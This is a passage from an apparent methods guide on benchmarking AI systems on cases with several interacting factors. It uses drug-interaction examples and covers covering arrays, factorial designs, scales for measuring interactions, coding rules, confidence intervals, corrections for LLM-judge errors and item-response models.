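Other work has used covering arrays to vary wording and order. *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn and colleagues, 2023) replaced words in a sentence with different combinations of synonyms. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) rearranged the four options in multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six are enough for any three options to appear in every order relative to one another. For some questions, GPT-3.5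 Turbo, an old model, changed its answer in at least half of the rearranged versions. A pharmacist could vary the order of drugs on a list in the same way.

### Measuring an interaction with four lists

When a system fails on a list of six drugs, any of the list's 15 pairs could be responsible, or none of them. The evaluator can look for the cause by removing drugs one at a time and retesting. A covering array is still poorly suited to estimating how much each interaction matters, because six lists give only six results, which are too few to estimate the effects of 45 pairs separately.

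Even the balanced array of four patients has this problem. A patient takes ibuprofen exactly when they take one of the other two drugs but not both. If the system does worse on the patients who take ibuprofen, the cause could be ibuprofen itself or some effect of the other two drugs.

A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of a few factors, usually many times each. To measure the interaction between iron and levothyroxine, an evaluator could start with patients who take metformin and amlodipine and prepare four versions of each patient's medication list. The invented figures below are the shares of reviews in which the system gets everything right.

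| | Without levothyroxine | With levothyroxine |
|---|---|---|
| Without iron | 95% | 90% |
| With iron | 90% | 70% |

Adding iron lowers success by 5 points when the patient doesn't take levothyroxine and by 20 points when they do, so the estimated interaction effect is 15 points. If the two drugs' separate effects added up, success with both would be 95 − 5 − 5 = 85%, but it is 70%.

The 15-point shortfall could mean that the system overlooks the need to take levothyroxine and iron some hours apart, or that it gets worse at checking the other doses as the list grows. To find out which, the evaluator could repeat the experiment with atorvastatin in place of levothyroxine, since atorvastatin can be taken at the same time as iron. If the shortfall disappears, the interaction between the drugs is the likely cause, but if it remains, the longer list is the more likely one.

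A full factorial design requires eight versions of each list for three drugs and 1,024 for ten. It is therefore most useful for the few combinations that a covering array or a pharmacist has already identified as worth measuring.

### Percentages and odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale a researcher uses. Suppose success is again 95% with neither drug and 90% with either one alone. The researcher could predict the success rate with both in at least three reasonable ways.

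| Method | Expected success with both drugs |
|---|---|
| Add the changes in percentage points | 95 − 5 − 5 = 85.0% |
| Multiply the proportional changes | 95% × (90/95) × (90/95) = 85.3% |
| Multiply the changes in odds | 81.0% |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 95% is odds of 19 to 1 and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Each drug multiplies the odds by 9/19. With both drugs, the odds are 19 × (9/19)² = 4.26 to 1, which is an 81.0% chance of success. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so statisticians call this additivity on the log-odds scale.

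An observed success rate of 70% would be lower than expected under all of these methods. But a rate of 83% would be two percentage points below the rate expected using the percentage scale and two above the rate expected using the log-odds scale. Two researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results about whether the drugs make each other harder to handle.

The scales give different results because a given change in odds has a smaller effect on percentages near 100%. Halving the odds lowers a 99% success rate to 98%, but a 50% rate to 33%.

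The second method matches the product baseline, since independent chances of success multiply. Logistic regression, a standard tool for analysing successes and failures, normally uses the third method. If the system succeeded 81% of the time with both drugs, a logistic regression would find no interaction, although that rate would be four percentage points below the product baseline. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results and publish all four success rates, so that others can repeat the calculation on another scale.

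### Impossible, common and dangerous combinations

Some combinations cannot occur, such as normal kidney function in a patient who depends on dialysis because of kidney failure. Evaluators need to distinguish these from combinations that are mistakes but do occur. For example, patients normally should not take two ACE inhibitors, but some have two on their medication lists. Catching such mistakes is part of a pharmacist's job, so a test that excluded them would be easier than the real work.

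Deleting impossible tests from a finished array can leave gaps. In the first table, patient 4 is the only one who takes ibuprofen without hydrochlorothiazide and the only one who takes lisinopril without hydrochlorothiazide, so removing that patient would leave both combinations untested. It is better to give the program that builds the array the rules about which combinations are impossible. Qin and colleagues describe a computer system with 36 possible configurations, two of which break a rule. Nine of the other 34 are enough to cover every valid pair. Strict rules can narrow a test considerably, as the compatibility filter did in Vasileva's longest prompts.

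A covering array includes rare combinations as readily as common ones, so its failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in practice. To estimate that, an evaluator has to weight each result by how often that combination occurs. The table shows this weighting for iron and levothyroxine, again with invented shares.

| Drugs taken | Share of patients | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 95% |
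| Iron only | 5% | 90% |
| Levothyroxine only | 4.5% | 90% |
| Both | 0.5% | 70% |

The simple average of the four success rates is about 86%, but the average weighted by each combination's share of patients is 94.4%. Those shares have to come from patients' full medication lists, because separate totals for each drug can give the wrong shares. Here 5.5% of patients take iron and 5% take levothyroxine. If the two were unrelated, about 0.28% of patients would take both, but the actual share is nearly twice that.

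Cody and colleagues measure coverage by calculating the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another, which could help with this step. They trained a model to recognize upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features, such as how dark it was. With digits rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs of features had all appeared in training, and 18% on the rest. The choice of features mattered, because coverage did not correlate with errors in early experiments that left one of the four out.

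A hospital could use the same measure to list the pairs of drugs that occur in its records but not in a benchmark, then add the most common ones first. But choosing by frequency alone would leave out some of the most important cases. If the system failed every patient who takes both iron and levothyroxine, the weighted average would fall by only 0.35 points. A combination found in one patient in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 patients.

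Pharmacists therefore need to add dangerous combinations by hand, including trios such as ibuprofen with the two blood-pressure drugs. Normand and colleagues likewise selected patients because they met an indicator of unsafe prescribing. These extra cases should count towards the overall average only in proportion to how often they occur. The hospital should also report each of them separately and set a minimum success rate for it, because a system could have a high average and still never warn about the ibuprofen.

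## How to count interactions and report results by count

Even if a hospital adds every dangerous combination it knows of to a benchmark, it may not know how many interactions each case contains. Evaluators need a rule for what counts as an interaction before they can report results by interaction count.

### A coding rule

Two factors interact if removing one changes the right handling of the other. A rater writes down the right handling of every factor in a case, then removes one factor at a time and checks whether the right handling of any other factor changes. If a change happens only when three factors are all present, the rater counts one three-way interaction rather than several pairs.

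The table applies the rule to the patient on eight drugs, the contract with the amended definition, and the switch from pounds to pence.

| Case | Factor removed | What changes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Iron | Levothyroxine no longer needs separate timing | Order two |
| Patient | Lisinopril or hydrochlorothiazide | The patient may be able to keep taking ibuprofen | Order three, because the danger needs all three drugs |
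| Contract | The amendment | Clause 9 covers the leak and lifts the cap | Order three, because the amendment matters only if the contract has both the cap and clause 9 |
| Code | The switch to pence | The checkout page should not divide by 100 | Order two |
| Code | The switch to pence | The cache no longer needs clearing | Order three, because an old price does harm only when the page divides it by 100 |

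The patient and the code change therefore have an interaction count of two, and the contract has a count of one.

Some counting decisions depend on the domain. A medical rule should name the drug reference that raters use and count only interactions that change what the patient should do, since databases also list many minor warnings. A legal rule has to specify the client's question, because the amendment would be irrelevant to a question about delivery dates. A software rule has to specify whether 30 edits that follow from one renaming count as 30 factors or one.

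Removing one factor at a time can miss an interaction if two factors cause the same problem. Suppose a patient takes potassium tablets with lisinopril and spironolactone, both of which can raise potassium. If the right decision is to stop the tablets, that may still be right after the rater removes either of the other drugs from the case. Raters should also compare how each factor is handled in the full case with how it is handled alone. If the handling differs but no single removal explains why, they should try removing two factors at once.

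Two raters should code the same sample of cases independently. Percentage agreement can make the rule look better than it is, because most pairs don't interact. Suppose the raters judge the 28 pairs on each of 50 drug lists, 1,400 pairs in all. Each marks 100 pairs as interactions, but only 60 pairs are marked by both. They agree on 94% of all pairs but on only 43% of those that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The raters should discuss their disagreements, revise the rule and test it on new cases.

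Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did something similar for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning. Written guides described six levels of each demand, with examples. Five people rated a sample of questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. They then settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings matched these closely, with an average correlation of 0.86, so the researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions. Interactions may be harder to rate this way, because a model that misses an interaction when reviewing a case could also miss it when labelling the case.

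### Matched cases

When simple and complex cases come from different patients, a difference in results has too many other possible explanations. Writing several versions of each case is better. The table shows versions of a four-entry list. The distractors are items that need no check, such as eye drops and moisturising cream.

| Version | Drugs to check | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor alone (four lists) | Metformin, amlodipine, iron or levothyroxine | 3 |
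| All together | Metformin, amlodipine, iron and levothyroxine | 0 |
| Interaction removed | Metformin, amlodipine, iron and atorvastatin | 0 |
| Distractors in place of the interacting drugs | Metformin and amlodipine | 2 |

If the system checks metformin and amlodipine less accurately on the second list than on the third, the interaction between iron and levothyroxine is probably interfering with those checks. The third list repeats the earlier swap of atorvastatin for levothyroxine, so the comparison separates the effect of the interaction from the effect of having more drugs to check. The comparison is fair only if the system checks atorvastatin and levothyroxine equally well when each is alone.

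Testing an interaction of order three also requires versions of the case with each pair of factors. Otherwise, a system that warned every patient on ibuprofen would get the dangerous combination right without detecting the interaction.

All versions should be about the same length and use the same answer format, because otherwise a longer list would require a longer answer. One option is a form with a line for every item on the list, including the distractors, and a final line for problems that involve more than one drug.

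The correct answers should also be balanced across simple and complex cases. If most simple cases need no change and most complex ones do, a system that tends to recommend changes will seem to handle complexity well. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such tendencies can affect rankings. Two of the 1,348 models compared had total scores that differed by only 14 on 5,761 questions. When the researchers removed each model's estimated advantage on questions with particular answers, such as "Yes" or option A, the two models moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

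Evaluators should record answers that are cut off or unreadable separately from wrong ones, as Sourav and Balwani (2026) did in *The Tell-Tale Trace* when testing models on logic problems. They also compared models mainly at difficulty levels where accuracy was between 30% and 90%. Accuracy of 2% leaves almost no room for a further drop, and 99% leaves too few failures to study. Sourav and Balwani chose those limits themselves, and evaluators should still report results outside them.

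### A table of results by count

Reporting only joint success can make a system look less able than it is. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. It is harder to pass than a single addition, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. They call this "amalgamation" and argue that it leads people to underestimate a system's abilities. The joint success rate still matters to someone who needs all ten answers, so a report should give both that rate and the success rate per addition.

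Matched cases make the product baseline simple to calculate. The system attempts each factor in a separate run, and the evaluator calculates the share of cases in which every run succeeds. This method doesn't use an average success rate, so it avoids the errors that come from pooling easy and hard cases.

The numbers below are invented. Each factor count has 300 cases, and every case with two or more factors contains one interaction. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

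| Factor count | Per-factor success | Interactions handled correctly | Joint success | Product baseline | Interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | None to handle | 96% (94–98) | 96% | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 97% | 89% (85–93) | 92% | 3 points (−1 to 7) |
| 4 | 94% | 92% | 74% (69–79) | 85% | 11 points (5 to 17) |
| 8 | 92% | 84% | 48% (42–54) | 72% | 24 points (18 to 30) |

A benchmark of single-factor cases would score this system at 96%, twice its 48% success rate on eight-factor cases. Accumulation alone would lower joint success from 96% to 72% at eight factors, and the interaction penalty accounts for the other 24 points. At two factors, the penalty is small enough that it could be due to chance.

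In the per-factor column, success on individual factors falls by only four points between one factor and eight. But 92% success on each of eight factors gives only 51% joint success if failures are independent (0.92⁸), so this load effect could account for 21 of the penalty's 24 points. Getting only 84% of interactions right would lower joint success further, to 43%. The observed rate is higher, at 48%, probably because some failures occur in the same cases. The developer of this system would gain more from reducing the load effect than from teaching it about more interactions.

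### Confidence intervals

The versions of one case are not independent, because a confusing patient history can cause failures in all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. The paper also suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Each matched set is a cluster, so the last row of the table has 300 clusters and 2,700 attempts.

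Another method is to resample the data many times and measure how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual rewordings for the same reason. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

Matched cases can also make a comparison more precise. In the last row, suppose the system succeeds on 130 cases in both the separate and joint runs, on 86 only in the separate runs, and on 14 only in the joint run. The penalty is then (86 − 14) ÷ 300 = 24 points, with a margin of error of about six points. If the joint and separate runs used two unrelated sets of 300 cases each, the margin of error would be almost eight points.

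### How many cases to test

The number of cases needed depends mostly on the size of the difference an evaluator wants to detect. For two separate groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (80% power), a comparison of 80% and 70% success rates needs about 290 cases per group. A 20-point difference, between 80% and 60%, needs only about 80 per group, but a 5-point difference, between 80% and 75%, needs almost 1,100. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, includes this calculation and a simulation for related cases.

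Testing a system on matched versions of each case reduces the number of cases needed. If its results on the two versions agree 76% of the time, instead of the 62% expected by chance, about 180 matched cases are enough to distinguish a score of 80% from one of 70%.

Repeated attempts also help when writing new cases is expensive. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. A second attempt at every question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, as much as adding 50% more questions would. With further attempts, the total reduction can't exceed two-thirds.

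Detecting rare failures requires larger samples. A system that fails 1% of cases would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A perfect result on 300 patients who take the dangerous ibuprofen combination is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients without a failure. Changing one patient's name and age 300 times would provide much weaker evidence than testing 300 different patients.

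### Pooling and reweighting

Few real cases may have exactly seven or eight factors, so an evaluator might combine neighbouring counts into groups, which should be narrow. If the system handles each factor correctly 96% of the time, its product baseline is 82% for five factors and 72% for eight. Two benchmarks that both report results for "five to eight factors" could therefore differ by up to ten points simply because they contain different proportions of five-factor and eight-factor cases. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results and report the average count in each.

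To estimate success in real work, the evaluator applies the coding rule to a random sample of real cases and weights each group's success rate by that group's share of the sample. Suppose a hospital rounds each patient's factor count to the nearest count tested and finds the shares below.

| Factor count | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | More than 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 10% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
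| Joint success | 96% | 89% | 74% | 48% | Not tested |

The simple average of the success rates in the four tested groups is 77%. Weighted by their shares of the hospital's patients, these groups contribute 65.3 percentage points to the overall success rate. The untested patients could add between zero and 4.8 points if the system does no better on them than on eight-factor cases. The overall estimate is therefore 65–70%, before allowing for sampling error in the success rates and the shares.

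Using a fitted curve to estimate the result for the untested group requires assuming that the trend continues. In the invented results, per-factor success at eight factors is 92%. If it stayed at 92%, the system would get every individual factor right in 26% of 16-factor cases. If it fell to 88%, that figure would be 13%.

Vasileva fitted an average curve to results on prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted results on longer prompts well, but predictions for individual models were less accurate. At twelve constraints, ten of the 15 models met more constraints than their own curves predicted, by about five points on average. These models kept meeting a few constraints that stay easy in long prompts. An accurate prediction of the average therefore doesn't justify extrapolating for a particular model.

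### Expert time and disputed counts

Labelling takes a lot of expert time. Three hundred lists of eight drugs contain 8,400 pairs, and many more groups of three. A drug database can flag the likely interactions, so a pharmacist has to check only those and a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how many interactions the database misses. Matched versions also save work, because the right dose of metformin, for example, is often the same on several lists.

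Experts will still disagree about some counts after discussion. Evaluators can calculate the results twice, using the lower count for every disputed case and then the higher one. If the decline appears both times, the dispute matters little. Evaluators should keep cases with disputed counts separate from those with uncertain clinical answers, since experts can agree that two drugs interact but disagree about what to do.

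### Judges that fail on complex cases

Evaluators often use an AI model to mark the answers. If that model misses the same interactions as the system it is marking, the results will not show the errors that the test is meant to detect.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a score. In their main example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so

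measured success = 0.9 × true success + 0.3 × (1 − true success)

This judge makes scores too high when true success is below 75% and too low when it is above. In the invented table, it would turn 96% into 88% and 48% into 59%, so a 48-point drop would look like a 29-point drop.

An evaluator who knows the judge's two error rates can reverse the calculation:

true success = (measured success − false accepts) ÷ (1 − false accepts − false rejects)

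For the eight-factor cases, this gives (0.588 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 48%. Estimating the judge's error rates requires answers that both people and the judge have marked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such answers are enough for a confidence interval less than ten points wide, if the judge marks a very large number of test answers.

The correction fails if the judge makes more errors on complex cases but the evaluator measures its error rates only on simple ones. Suppose the judge accepts 50% of wrong answers on eight-factor cases. The measured score would be 69%, and correcting it with the 30% rate from simple cases would give 65% instead of the true 48%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates applies to every model being tested, and the same caution applies to factor counts. Evaluators should have people mark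 a sample of answers at each factor count.

Interference can also affect judges. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the verdicts a judge gave when it marked up to ten criteria together with those it gave when it marked them one at a time. Qwen3-32B's verdict on a single criterion was the same both ways 89% of the time, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of the medical conversations. Random variation explains little of this, since the models' verdicts matched at least 98% of the time across repeats of the same evaluation.

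Marking one criterion at a time avoids this kind of interference, but the judge can still be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' tests of ordinary requests, each AI judge used a single call to mark all of a task's criteria that needed judgement, so some of the decline on longer lists could come from the judges' errors.

The list of criteria needs a separate line for each interaction. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, follows the common practice of writing criteria whose scores don't depend on one another. This makes marking clearer, but if the list had only one line per drug, a review that missed the interaction between iron and levothyroxine would still get full marks. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers for each line, which would show whether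 it makes more errors on interactions.

### Developers who train for the test

Once results by interaction count become public, developers may train their systems on similar cases. This is useful if the skill carries over to real work, but a system might learn only the pattern of the test. If every list contains exactly one dangerous pair, the system could learn to stop after reporting one pair.

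Including lists with no interactions and lists with several makes this shortcut less useful. Evaluators can also keep some cases private and regularly write new ones with different drugs. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US standards agency has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. If a system does much better on public eight-factor cases than on equally difficult private ones, its public results probably overstate its ability.

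### Difficulty without counting

An item-response model estimates how hard each question is from which AI systems get it right, so nobody has to count factors. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability and each question a difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Raising the difficulty by one unit divides the odds by about 2.7, which would lower an 80% chance to about 60%.

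Such a model can find hard questions that a count would miss. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to estimate question difficulty from the results of 22 models. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, says that the writers' difficulty ratings for a set of science questions were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models.

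Counts can also predict difficulty poorly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated difficulty with the number of reasoning steps in two sets of mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.49 for school word problems but −0.08 for competition problems. Extra steps may still make competition problems harder, since the problems with few steps may require harder steps. Matched cases separate the number of steps from their difficulty because the same parts appear alone and together.

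A difficulty estimate doesn't explain why a question is hard. To look for reasons, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, showed an AI model groups of easy and hard questions, asked it how they differed, and tested its suggestions on other questions. In a set of logic problems, those that involved putting at least five things in order were about 1.4 units harder on average than the rest, enough to lower an 80% chance of success to about 50%. When the researchers edited questions to add or remove suggested features, difficulty generally shifted in the expected direction, which is better evidence of a cause than a difference between groups.

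The largest effect they list for school mathematics came from faulty reference answers, not from complexity. About 1% of the problems had faulty answers, and these were 3.7 units harder than the others. An evaluator who treated the hardest questions as the most complex would therefore count many of these faulty problems as complex. But difficulty estimates are a good way to find them, since a simple case that every strong system fails is worth rechecking.

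| | Results grouped by count | Item-response model |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A coding rule and expert labels | Results from many systems on the same questions |
| What it reveals | Whether success falls as factors or interactions are added | Which questions are hard, for any reason |
| What it can miss | Difficulty unrelated to the count | Why a question is hard |
| Effect of adding new systems | None on the groups | Can change the difficulty estimates |

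A single difficulty scale also assumes that the same questions are hard for every system. Luo and colleagues found two AI models whose scores differed by only seven questions out of 5,761, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. If one medical system struggles with long lists and another with rare drugs, one difficulty number per patient would hide that difference. Luo and colleagues' version of the statistical model accounts for such differences by estimating how well each system suits each question.

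Evaluators can combine the two methods by using factor count and interaction count to predict difficulty in an item-response model. Difficulty that the counts don't predict would then point to faulty answers or other causes. The simplest such model adds the same amount of difficulty for every factor, which doesn't fit the product baseline. At 96% success per factor, a second factor adds 0.71 units of difficulty, but an eighth adds only 0.15. Evaluators who assume equal steps could therefore mistake the ordinary accumulation of errors for a change in how the system handles longer cases, so they should estimate difficulty separately for each count and compare the estimates with the baseline.
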